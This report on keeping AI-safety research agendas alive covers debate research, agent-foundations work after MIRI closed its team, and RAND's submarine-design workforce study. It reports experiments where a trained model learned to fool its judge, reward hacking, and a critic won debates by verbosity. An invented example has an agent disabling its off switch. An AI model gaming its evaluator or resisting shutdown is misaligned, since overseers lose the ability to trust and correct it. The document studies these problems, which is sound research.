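The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2024, dropped that assumption. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial computing time, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from exponentially more.

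The same three researchers took up Barnes and Christiano's problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits a question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it argues is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of about 50 per cent without knowing which is false.

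The method requires stability, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, a correct argument may not win, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. So a gap in the theory should reduce the system's usefulness before it reduces its safety.

A written problem, an established field and Geoffrey Irving all helped keep the debate agenda going, and it's hard to separate their effects. The field may matter most in the long run. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the debate papers alongside a 1977 paper on probabilistic computation and a result about Boolean circuits. A theorist who knows that older work already has much of the training needed to extend the agenda.

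### A safety case and a government fund

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the argument is that debate training can help to produce honest systems if the judge's rewards are trustworthy. It also rests on the assumptions that training settles down, that the system explores enough, and that obfuscated arguments can be avoided.

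A safety case is useful to a successor because it shows how the unsolved problems relate to each other. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a list of questions for outside researchers, asks whether theory can be used to detect that training has not converged, since the guarantees fail if it hasn't. It also asks how to limit the damage when a method makes a system honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in 10,000, a system answering a million questions a day could still give 100 dishonest answers daily. Its recommended reading includes the 2018 paper, the prover-estimator debate paper and the safety case.

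The list belongs to the Alignment Project, a fund that opened for applications in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial £15 million with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million. More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions had applied, and UK AISI funded 60 of them.

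Many of the fund's questions concern debate and related methods. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* attributes this to what AISI's own teams and collaborators had worked on, not to a judgement that these questions matter more. One researcher's move into government can therefore put an agenda in front of hundreds of applicants. However, the successful projects range from mathematics to economics, so the total is a poor measure of how much money went to debate.

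### The evidence in 2026

Experiments in 2026 suggest that debate can help, but only under certain conditions. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helped a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

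A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the 2018 analogy, by contrast, longer debates let the judge settle harder problems. Results from five pairs of models can't rule out that long debates will matter on harder tasks, but they don't yet support that part of the theory.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate at Google DeepMind. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model acted as judge and awarded points. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it, and then fell much less. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about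 45 per cent of the gap.

The gain at the peak is small, but the lasting accuracy may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The critic also needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it learned to win nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to reward. When the researchers weakened the judge further, an extra round of debate did help, a result somewhat more favorable to the original theory.

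The newest evidence on human judges comes from Carro and colleagues, most of them at universities in Argentina and Europe. They recruited 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics and recorded what each person believed beforehand. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. In groups where the votes of more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result.

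Results were less consistent with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. This matters because human time is expensive, so developers would want models to judge most debates.

Carro and colleagues also show that people outside the original group can extend the agenda. None of them wrote the 2018 paper or the NYU study, and a leading conference accepted their new work. The 2018 paper had suggested using several judges and giving more weight to better ones, in case people simply believed what they wanted to hear. Carro and colleagues could draw on recent papers and an active field, not just old documents.

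### Thinly staffed, but not dormant

Debate research was probably quietest between Barnes and Christiano's update in 2020 and the first QuALITY debates in 2022. Few people worked on it for about two years, but Barnes was still discussing the problem publicly, and the gap was hardly long enough for the agenda to become dormant.

The debate case therefore can't show whether a university post would help people restart an agenda after ten years of silence. It is better evidence that such posts can prevent a gap in the work, though debate had unusual advantages. One of its founders went on to run a major AI company, and another advised a government. AI developers also need better ways to judge their models, whether or not they care about the original agenda. A more obscure agenda might have disappeared even with a university post.

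### What a university post protects

A professor with a permanent salary can keep supervising students and reading new papers after an alignment funder leaves. This preserves expert judgement but doesn't pay for experiments. All 19 participants in the NYU study, for example, were on the university's payroll, and their wages had to be funded.

Outside grants may also make academics less independent than they look. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. UK AISI lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. If the large laboratories lost interest in alignment research, part of this money could disappear.

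Doctoral students can help with an agenda and later take it over. A short fellowship can introduce someone to an agenda, but a doctorate gives them years to watch attempts fail and learn why. Malviya Thakur and colleagues' results for university projects suggest that students are less likely to keep the code running.

A course is probably the easiest way to establish an agenda at a university. The teacher has to explain the agenda to people who don't already believe in it, and their questions expose missing steps. Debate fits easily into an existing course on complexity theory, because a lecturer who has just proved the theorem in Sipser's book can present the 2018 result in a few minutes. The obfuscated-arguments problem would then make a good project. An agenda with no connection to a standard subject would need its own course, which the department may drop when the lecturer leaves.

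### Drift towards publishable versions

Academics need publications, and the results that reviewers accept may not be the ones the agenda needs. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Later studies have mostly tested whether debate beats a baseline by more than chance would explain. By that standard, Carro and colleagues' result with human judges is a success, even though more than two in five judges chose the wrong answer after reading the debate. The standard for success has become easier to meet since 2019, though the questions differ too much between studies to say that debate itself has got worse.

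The choice of task can also drift. Hiding a passage from the judge makes for a clean experiment, but Elasky and colleagues point out that some of the gains may come from debaters fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Many machine-learning papers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and vote, with no judge. A successor searching for the agenda will have to sort through these papers.

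Some drift is healthy. The move from physics puzzles to stories led to the first clear success on a realistic task, and comparing results with a baseline can reveal a small benefit that a 90 per cent target would miss. A funder could limit the harm from drift by asking grant holders to report the original measure alongside the one they prefer to publish.

### Slow hiring, departures and the price of a grant

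University research and government grants both take time. The NYU team ran its first pilots in autumn 2022 and published in November 2023, so a single experiment took about a year even with most of the researchers already in place. A new doctoral student usually has to wait for the next admissions round. The Alignment Project's first grant round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, but the government didn't announce the awards until 20 February 2026. A team that learns in spring that it will close in summer can't count on either route, so it needs an academic partner before it is in trouble.

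AI laboratories also compete for the same people. Bowman's two affiliations helped ideas pass between NYU and Anthropic, but such a connection also makes it easier for a professor to leave for a laboratory, and students may then lose the only supervisor who knows the agenda. Two small groups at different universities are safer than one large group. It is safer still for students to work on problems that belong to an established field, since someone else in the department may be able to take over their supervision.

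The Alignment Project's grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 according to UK AISI, give some idea of the cost. The first 60 projects probably received no more than £450,000 each on average, since the whole fund was £27 million. The smallest grant is the better guide for a dormant agenda. It might pay for part of a doctorate or some of a researcher's time, depending on the university's fees and overheads.

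If there is a one-in-five chance that someone will restart the agenda, a £50,000 grant would have to save that person £250,000 to be worthwhile only as a way of keeping the agenda revivable, which is a lot to expect from one student's work. But unlike an archive, the grant also pays for new research, so the expected saving doesn't have to cover its whole cost.

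## Agent foundations after MIRI closed its team: fellowships, small grants and part-time work

Debate research survived after its founders left OpenAI because they and others had somewhere to continue it. Agent foundations, an older and more abstract alignment agenda, had a harder time. In June 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed the team that had worked on it for years, and the researchers had to find their own funding. Since then, private donors, a very small laboratory and a few short training programmes have kept parts of the work going.

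### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoning. Researchers investigate what it means for a system to have beliefs and aims, and how such a system should decide what to do. They mostly work with equations that describe simplified agents, rather than with trained models. One long-running problem is whether an agent that can modify itself will keep its safety rules.

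Take an invented delivery system that scores a point for each parcel and normally delivers 100 a day. Its owners switch it off on 2 per cent of days, when it delivers nothing, so it can expect

0.98 × 100 = 98 parcels a day

Suppose a system that cares only about delivering parcels could keep its off switch disabled by giving up the time it needs for one parcel a day. It would then deliver 99 a day, so it will disable the switch. A rule against doing so helps only if the system would also choose to keep the rule. Theorists say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it will preserve it whenever they modify themselves or build a successor.

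The problem is hard because the successor may be more capable than the agent, which then can't predict its behavior in detail. People trust a good chess program to win without knowing its moves, because they know its goal. A useful tiling theorem would give conditions under which an agent can trust its successor on similarly general grounds. Those conditions might also help people decide when to trust an AI system, or show how to build one that lets people correct it.

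Agent foundations research needs little equipment, so reviving it would require almost no code repair. But nearly everything valuable is in papers, notes and people's heads. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's team from 2017 to 2024, wrote after leaving that many results and ideas on tiling were still unpublished.

### MIRI's reasons and the objections

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. In 2017 MIRI turned to research that needed more engineering, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that this research had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, and their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

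Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the agent foundations team. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI said both had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided it was best to part ways. They praised the team's work and said its members, including Scott Garrabrant, would continue as independent researchers.

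Demski accepts much of the argument about time. He has written that research this abstract often takes decades to become useful in practice, and may come too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. But half of the researchers in MIRI's poll expected to wait longer than nine years, and one expected 52. If there is a reasonable chance of a long wait, somebody may want the agenda later even if MIRI was right to stop funding it.

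Several readers disagreed with the decision in comments under the newsletter. One pointed out that MIRI was campaigning for a halt to AI development, and that a halt is only useful if researchers use the extra time. A commenter who spoke for MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders had too little hope in this agenda.

Another reader had drafted an open letter arguing that agent foundations should be ready for a period when AI systems could help with research. The results on the Erdős problems have strengthened that argument since 2024. A successor with a precisely stated tiling conjecture could now have an AI agent work on it for a few hundred dollars. But much of agent foundations consists of finding the right definitions, and there is much less evidence that agents can do that.

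The reader who wrote the letter never published it. After talking to the team, the reader decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and could raise its own money. The reader spent some weeks looking for a charity to handle the team's administration, but the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Someone else replied that the researchers shouldn't try to agree on these, and that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was a better start. Independence may well suit theorists, who can work alone, but it also leaves nobody responsible for maintaining the problem list, keeping the unpublished notes or teaching the next student.

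### Abram Demski's patrons

Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the future of MIRI's agent foundations team, and then job and grant applications, had already taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. He opened a Patreon account so that supporters could pay him monthly.

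Readers immediately told Demski that he was asking for too little. The highest level of support was $50 a month, and one reader had chosen it partly because it was the highest. Somebody soon signed up at a new $500 level. Demski later put his yearly budget at $144,000, which included full-time pay at $60 an hour and $19,200 for health insurance for himself and a dependant. He thought he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere. He would have needed 240 supporters at $50 a month to cover that budget.

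By the time he drafted a larger funding request, Patreon was bringing in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of the budget. At $60 an hour, that pays for about 400 hours a year, roughly one day a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy, gave him $10,000 but rejected his main application. A private donor then agreed to support him, but arranging the transfer took about six months and some legal advice. Demski also found funding for 2026, and in January of that year he began looking for money for 2027.

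Patrons kept Demski in contact with the agenda, but a single donor's funding let him work on it full-time. This arrangement is fragile. Demski said that other people who had worked on tiling had moved on, and that he knew of nobody still working on it except his own students.

Since leaving, Demski has written one paper for each of the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, and a blog post for every day of November 2025. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were certain. The second relaxed that assumption, so that any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski calls this advance on the old problem incremental.

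He was less successful at preserving the explanation. He recorded most of his weekly meetings with students in spring 2025 so that other people could learn the agenda, but he disliked listening to himself and could hardly bear to review the edits. Only two recordings were public when he reported on the project the following January. Many researchers would have the same difficulty, and a funder could solve it by paying someone a few hundred dollars to edit the videos.

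Working openly was a change for Demski, who wrote that MIRI's secretive research had left him feeling burned out and that he thought secrecy slowed the work by removing outside feedback. He still believes some research should stay private because it could make dangerous AI easier to build. But if a group keeps its results private and then closes, a successor may never learn that they exist. A closing group should at least decide who will hold the private notes and when that person may share them.

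His interests have also changed. When he first drafted his funding request, he gave himself a 75 per cent chance of spending at least 60 per cent of the year on tiling. By early 2026 he was placing much of his hope in another researcher Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Donors who fund a person keep that person's judgement in use, but the agenda may change.

### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

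Training successors is harder for the learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy leads, because newcomers have to master a large body of unusual mathematics before they can contribute. The agenda aims to describe intelligent agents precisely enough to prove that a method of aligning them works under stated assumptions.

Learning theory studies how well an algorithm can perform when it starts with limited information. Many of its guarantees assume that one of the algorithm's hypotheses describes the world completely and correctly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption is implausible for an advanced AI. The world contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no hypothesis the AI can handle will describe everything. An ordinary Bayesian agent,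 which assigns probabilities to complete descriptions and updates them as evidence comes in, can then become confident in a wrong one.

Kosoy and her colleague Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world and leave the rest open. In the simplest setting, the agent values an option x under a hypothesis h at

v(x) = min E[r(x, y)]

where r is the reward, y is the outcome, E is the average, and the minimum is over all the probability distributions that h allows.

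Suppose, using invented numbers, that option A yields a reward half the time. Option B yields one somewhere between 30 and 90 per cent of the time, and the agent has no reason to think any rate in that range is more likely than another. A Bayesian agent that treats all the rates as equally likely expects 60 per cent and chooses B. An infra-Bayesian agent values B at its lowest rate, 30 per cent, and chooses A. It may give up some reward on average in return for a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing how likely each rate is.

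The agent also has to learn which hypothesis is true. The usual measure of its progress is regret, the total reward it misses over T rounds:

R = TV* − E[total reward]

V* is the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy had already shown that for a large class of problems regret need only grow like √T. If we ignore constants, the shortfall is about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. But she had not shown that a computer could work out the agent's choices in a reasonable time.

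In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) presented an algorithm for a special case of robust bandits. It keeps regret close to √T, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so a fast exact method for those almost certainly doesn't exist. They call the result "a small step" towards the learning algorithms that alignment may need.

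Someone could follow the two-option example in a few minutes. To judge whether Kosoy and Pathak's theorem was the right next step, they would need to know learning theory, geometry and complexity theory, and have a view about which assumptions matter for alignment. That is a lot to learn in a three-month fellowship.

### The funding of a small laboratory

Kosoy runs the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated request for money to hire a third researcher, lists only herself and Appel as the team and says they had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from five sources, including MIRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. MIRI apparently continued to support some mathematical alignment research outside the organization.

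The cost was about $200,000 per named researcher, though the total may include other people's work. That is more than Demski's budget, but it lets the group lose one funder and continue. CORAL had room for a third researcher and could train them, but the request for money to pay their salary raised nothing.

Vinayak Pathak was at CORAL by October 2026, so the laboratory had brought in someone beyond the original pair, though it is unclear whether he came through a fellowship. On her profile page, Kosoy describes herself as a doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university, and says that her doctoral research and her work at CORAL are "one and the same". This connects the agenda to a university without dividing her time.

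CORAL has been productive for its size. Kosoy announced two papers in April and June 2025, before the one with Pathak. With Demski's two papers and the one by Aryal and colleagues, at least six papers on these two agendas have come out since MIRI closed its team. That is enough to call both agendas active, though the number of papers is weak evidence of their quality.

### How a fellowship stream works

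To start a fellowship stream, a mentor describes a project, and a programme advertises it and collects applications. The mentor chooses a few people and meets them every week or so for several months. The trainees usually finish with a paper, a blog post or some code. Some programmes pay for an extension if the work is going well. This is particularly important for theoretical work, because trainees may spend the first months entirely on learning the background.

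Demski ran his 2025 stream through AI Safety Camp, which matches trainees with research projects. He chose four people for about three months of individual mentoring and gave weekly presentations that others could attend. Two of the trainees, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*, which he had drafted the year before. The weekly meetings continued after the programme ended, and anyone interested could ask to join.

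MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, has offered a stream mentored by Kosoy. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes its project as building a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. Demski also mentored for MATS in summer 2026, so the programme still trains people in this kind of work.

Other programmes are more explicitly meant for speculative research. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation to PIBBSS, a fellowship that mainly supports basic research with a low chance of success. By comparison, the donor estimated that MATS's technical research was about half basic and half applied. The donor argued that the speculative work might be critical if alignment turns out to be unusually hard, or if there is more time than expected. A funder with a dormant theoretical agenda would have a similar reason to choose a programme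 like PIBBSS.

AFFINE is shorter and broader. It brought thirty fellows to the Czech Republic for a month, with Demski among the mentors. Each week had four days of talks and workshops and two days of sessions that participants organised, and fellows also taught one another. The organisers want people to question the field's basic concepts before choosing a problem. They report a very positive reaction from participants, but this is weak evidence because people often enjoy a month of good conversation whether or not it changes their careers. When the organisers sought funding to prepare a second seminar, they planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

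The mentor's time is a small part of the cost. If Demski spent seven hours a week on four trainees and a presentation, a three-month stream would take about 90 hours, or roughly $5,500 at his own rate. Paying four trainees for those three months at the $2,500 a month that AISafety.info paid its full-time editors would cost $30,000, before any office, travel or administration. Many part-time streams avoid most of that expense by taking students who already have another source of income.

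### Fourteen trainees build an infra-Bayesian agent

The best recent example of outsiders extending Kosoy's agenda came from SPAR, a part-time research programme where Paul Rapoport mentored a stream of 14 people, 13 from different universities and one independent. They built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Until then, almost all work on the theory had been definitions and proofs.

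Their program stores the agent's beliefs as a finite set of simple rules. Each rule values a plan f at

a(f) = λE[f] + b

Here E[f] is the plan's average return under one probability distribution, λ is a weight, and b accounts for possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. The agent values the plan at the lowest value any of the rules gives. In theory the set of rules is infinite, but most of them never give the lowest value, so the team needed to store only the corners of the set, much as a list of corners is enough to describe a polygon.

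Aryal and colleagues checked that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one when there is no open-ended uncertainty, which gave them a known answer to compare against. They then tested it on a small problem with such uncertainty, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learning agents.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the opaque box. The standard agents did worse because they assume the environment doesn't depend on their policy.

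None of the 15 people on the paper is from CORAL. They could use papers going back to 2020 and more recent explanations, including some by Brittany Gelb that they cite several times. Their work is much closer to strangers extending an agenda than the expert work on Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders was. Still, the problems were tiny, with no changing state for the agent to track, and the paper was accepted at a workshop, which is easier than getting into a main conference. CORAL was also active throughout, so the team could have asked its members for help, whereas a successor to a dormant agenda might have nobody to ask.

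Programming is also much easier to divide among many part-time people than a difficult proof is. One person could write the update rule while another built the test problems. If each of the fourteen trainees worked ten hours a week for twelve weeks, the stream had 1,680 hours of labour, nearly a full-time year.

### Who stayed and who can lead

Kosoy's MATS trainees have produced research too. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit where Kosoy directs AI research, reported in mid-2024 on the trainees' recent work on a simple model of computation and on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents. An earlier project, *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, took an idea from Kosoy's notes and tried to repair some known faults in it. The trainees examined several mathematical settings and reported that none worked. Publishing this was useful because a later student can start with the settings they didn't try.

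None of these trainees appears in Kosoy's later description of her team. After several years of mentoring, the central group was still its original two people, Kosoy and Appel, and Appel had been writing about infra-Bayesianism since 2020. This doesn't mean the training failed, because the trainees may be doing related research elsewhere and CORAL had little money to hire them.

There are signs that others can now teach the subject. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* starts with the reasons for the theory and reviews ordinary reinforcement learning before generalising. Kosoy published video lectures in October 2024 and asked in February 2025 who would be interested in a mentorship programme for her agenda. In December 2025 Gelb published a long article that applies a version of the theory to problems like Newcomb's.

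Rapoport is the clearest case of a trainee becoming a mentor. He appears to be the same Paul Rapoport whom Demski mentored in spring 2025. If so, he was leading his own 14-person stream about a year later. He trained on tiling and then led a project on infra-Bayesianism, which suggests that researchers can move between neighbouring theoretical agendas. A funder may therefore get more from supporting a small field than from trying to keep a trainee on one agenda.

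Leading that project was easier than leading the agenda would be, because the theory already specified what the agent should do and the team had to write a program that did it. Kosoy chooses which theorems are worth attempting, and she wrote or co-wrote all three recent CORAL papers. If she stopped, Appel would be the obvious person to consult, and Rapoport or Gelb might be able to train newcomers. It is less clear that anyone she mentored could take over directing the agenda.

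### When no jobs follow

Critics of fellowship streams can argue that they mostly produce beginners, who leave because nobody offers them a job, so the money is spent teaching the same introductory material repeatedly. CORAL's unsuccessful request supports this argument. So does Demski's search for funding, since even with more than a decade of research experience, he needed a private donor to continue full-time.

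Defenders can reply that an agenda needs only a few of its trainees to stay. Whether that is right depends on how long they stay. In a steady programme, the number of former trainees still working on the agenda is roughly

trainees per year × share who stay × average years they stay

If a stream takes four people a year and one from each intake stays for three years, about three former trainees will be at work at any time. If the one who stays can afford only six months, the average falls to half a person. Doubling the intake would raise it to one, while giving each trainee who stays an additional year's salary would raise it to one and a half.

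The records of individual streams partly support both sides. Of Demski's four trainees, two became co-authors and one apparently became a mentor. One in four would be an excellent rate for producing mentors, but with only four people the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. Demski had also selected them as especially promising. Kosoy's MATS trainees produced several pieces of research, but none was on her team when she sought a third researcher. It is too early to know how many of Rapoport's 14 will continue.

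To show whether it is keeping research agendas alive, a programme should report how many people from each stream are still working on that stream's agenda after two years, and how many have supervised someone else. Its overall employment rate wouldn't show this, because it would also count a trainee who spends a summer on infra-Bayesianism and then takes a job testing language models. That trainee is a success for the programme, and possibly for AI safety, but does little to keep infra-Bayesianism alive.

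Former trainees who understand the vocabulary could join if the research restarts, and they would probably need less time to prepare than newcomers, so there is good reason to keep their contact details. But they will have forgotten some of the mathematics, and AI companies may be paying them far more than a small grant could.

A funder with $130,000 could pay for four streams at about $30,000 each, or run one and offer the best trainee $100,000 for the following year, which is about the least Demski thought he could live on comfortably. The second plan looks better for an agenda as difficult as Kosoy's, because a year of further work might turn a capable beginner into someone who can choose problems, while three more streams would give twelve people the same introduction. More streams may be better for an agenda that is easier to learn or has plenty of employers.

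### One or two days a week

Paying an experienced researcher part-time is cheaper than either plan. One eight-hour day a week for 46 weeks is 368 hours, which costs about $22,000 at Demski's rate. The researcher needs another source of income and, in the United States, probably health insurance from elsewhere. Insurance for two people in Demski's budget cost nearly as much as a year of this part-time work.

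A plausible year might look like this, with the hours invented apart from the estimate for a stream:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from people using the work | 40 |
| Reading new papers and correcting the problem list | 100 |
| Reviewing drafts | 50 |
| Supervising a three-month stream of four trainees | 90 |
| The researcher's own work on the agenda | 88 |

The first four tasks are easy to do on separate days. Meyer's experience with TransformerLens is encouraging, because he began part-time and cleared a long backlog of contributions within a month. Reviewing a theorist's draft takes more specialised knowledge, but it can usually wait until the following week.

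The 88 hours for original research are a bigger problem because they amount to 11 working days spread over a year. A theorist who has just remembered where a proof went wrong may have to stop for a week and then spend a morning recalling it. Working two days a week would cost about $44,000 and leave 456 hours for research if the other tasks took no longer. That much time might be enough for a modest paper each year, but a major change in the theory probably needs someone who can think about it for months.

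Part-time work is much more productive when the other job is on a related subject. Kosoy's doctorate covers the same research as her work at CORAL, so progress in one counts toward the other. A lecturer in learning theory might keep up with the mathematics without extra pay. Someone who writes unrelated software four days a week has to do all their reading on the fifth, and will probably fall behind unless little new work is being published.

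Paying a researcher only to answer questions and supervise, and not to do their own research, would save money but would preserve the agenda as it was when full-time work stopped. A mentor has to tell students which problems are promising now, and Demski's view of that changed within about a year. Someone who no longer attempts any of the problems will find it harder to notice when a new method has made an old one solvable.

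## Keeping a design team through a gap: nuclear submarines

A researcher who works on an agenda one or two days a week costs far less than a full team, but funders have little data on how many people are worth keeping through a gap. In 2005 the US Navy faced the same problem on a much larger scale, and asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to calculate how many submarine designers to keep.

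The design of the Virginia-class attack submarine was nearly finished. The next new design would replace the Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, and the Navy's shipbuilding plan implied that work on it would start around 2014. American engineers had never before gone without a new nuclear submarine to design, so nobody knew from experience what would be lost in a gap.

Two shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News, did most of this design work. Each could cut its design staff as the work ran out and hire again in 2014, or it could cut only to a chosen minimum and keep paying those people even when they had too little to do. Keeping people costs money in every year of the gap, while letting them go costs money later, because the yard has to recruit and train a new team that works more slowly at first.

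### How RAND modelled the two strategies

RAND's 2007 study, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities*, simulated each yard's workforce in three-month steps. In each step some people retired, resigned or lost their jobs, the yard hired others if it had work for them, and everyone who stayed gained experience. In simplified form, the work they completed was

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + …

where n is the number of people at each level of experience and q is their productivity. Ten veterans and ten newcomers who are half as productive do the work of 15 veterans. Unfinished work carried over to the next step. The costs included wages, overheads, recruitment, training and severance pay.

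A yard couldn't catch up by hiring everyone at once, because newcomers need experienced colleagues to learn from. In one worked example, a yard could increase its staff by at most a quarter each year, and a newcomer took eight years to become fully productive. At that rate a team needs more than six years to grow from 25 people to 100, even if nobody leaves. A yard that kept 25 of the 100 people it would need at the peak finished the new design 20 per cent late and paid 15 per cent more than a yard that kept all 100. A yard that kept 50 finished on time and paid 9 per cent more. These percentages leave out what the yards saved on pay by keeping smaller teams during the gap.

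RAND also added 1 per cent to the cost of a design for every 1 per cent it ran late. It based this on four earlier programmes, which is thin evidence. Cost and schedule both grew by 12 per cent on the Virginia class, but on the Seawolf class cost grew by 212 per cent and schedule by 107 per cent. A difficult design can also both run late and cost more, so these figures don't show that delay itself raises the cost.

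### About 800 people at one yard and 1,050 at the other

For its baseline, RAND assumed that the new design would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work, as the Virginia class had. It calculated the results separately for each shipyard, assuming that yard did the whole job.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | About 800 | About 1,050 |
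| Delay if the yard lets people go and rebuilds | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cost of keeping the extra people during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total for the gap and the new design, if it keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total if it lets them go and rebuilds | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

These numbers include the staff each yard needed for its remaining work (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*). Electric Boat expected to always have other work for at least 400 people, so about half of its 800 would be surplus at the quietest point. Newport News would lose more by rebuilding, partly because its largest project, a new class of aircraft carrier, was due to end in about 2015 and would leave it with fewer experienced people.

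The best number of staff to keep depended a good deal on the size of the job and how easily the yards could hire and retain people, but hardly at all on when the new design started.

| What RAND changed | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Start date, from 2009 to 2018 | 750 to 850 | 1,000 to 1,050 |
| Workload, 30 per cent lower or higher | 550 to 1,000 | 700 to 1,200 |
| Hiring, productivity and resignations, all better or all worse | 650 to 1,000 | 750 to 1,300 |

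The cost of waiting varied much more. Each year of delay before the start added about $100 million at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News. Keeping somewhat too many people was fairly safe, however, because Electric Boat could keep as many as 1,400 before rebuilding the team became cheaper.

The yards supplied most of the data on hiring and productivity, and they had an interest in being paid to keep their staff. RAND compared their figures with those of other shipyards. It also assumed that designers who supported existing submarines could not train newcomers for the new design, which made rebuilding look more expensive. But it left out the risk that good engineers would avoid such an unstable industry, or that a yard would give up submarine design. Given these uncertainties, the 10 per cent saving at Electric Boat is much less convincing than the 36 per cent saving at Newport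 News.

### The Navy's own design centre

The Navy also employs engineers who test new designs and develop parts that private companies can't or won't make. Many work on hulls and machinery at its Carderock centre. Specialists there estimated that a full submarine design needed 349 people, and that a core of 170 would preserve enough knowledge to rebuild from.

The core would cost about $55 million a year at the centre's usual annual rate of $323,000 a person, which also helped to pay for its test facilities. Other submarine work brought in $23 million, so RAND recommended that the Navy pay a further $30 million to $35 million a year during the gap. Without that money, Carderock would lose its submarine team even if it dismissed no one, because the engineers would move to funded projects unrelated to submarines.

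### Giving retained staff real work

RAND warned that keeping designers on the payroll would not by itself preserve their skills. Both yards believed that people who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency in new design. Support work meant fixing problems in one system at a time, while a new design requires someone to make all the systems fit together.

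RAND considered several kinds of substitute work:

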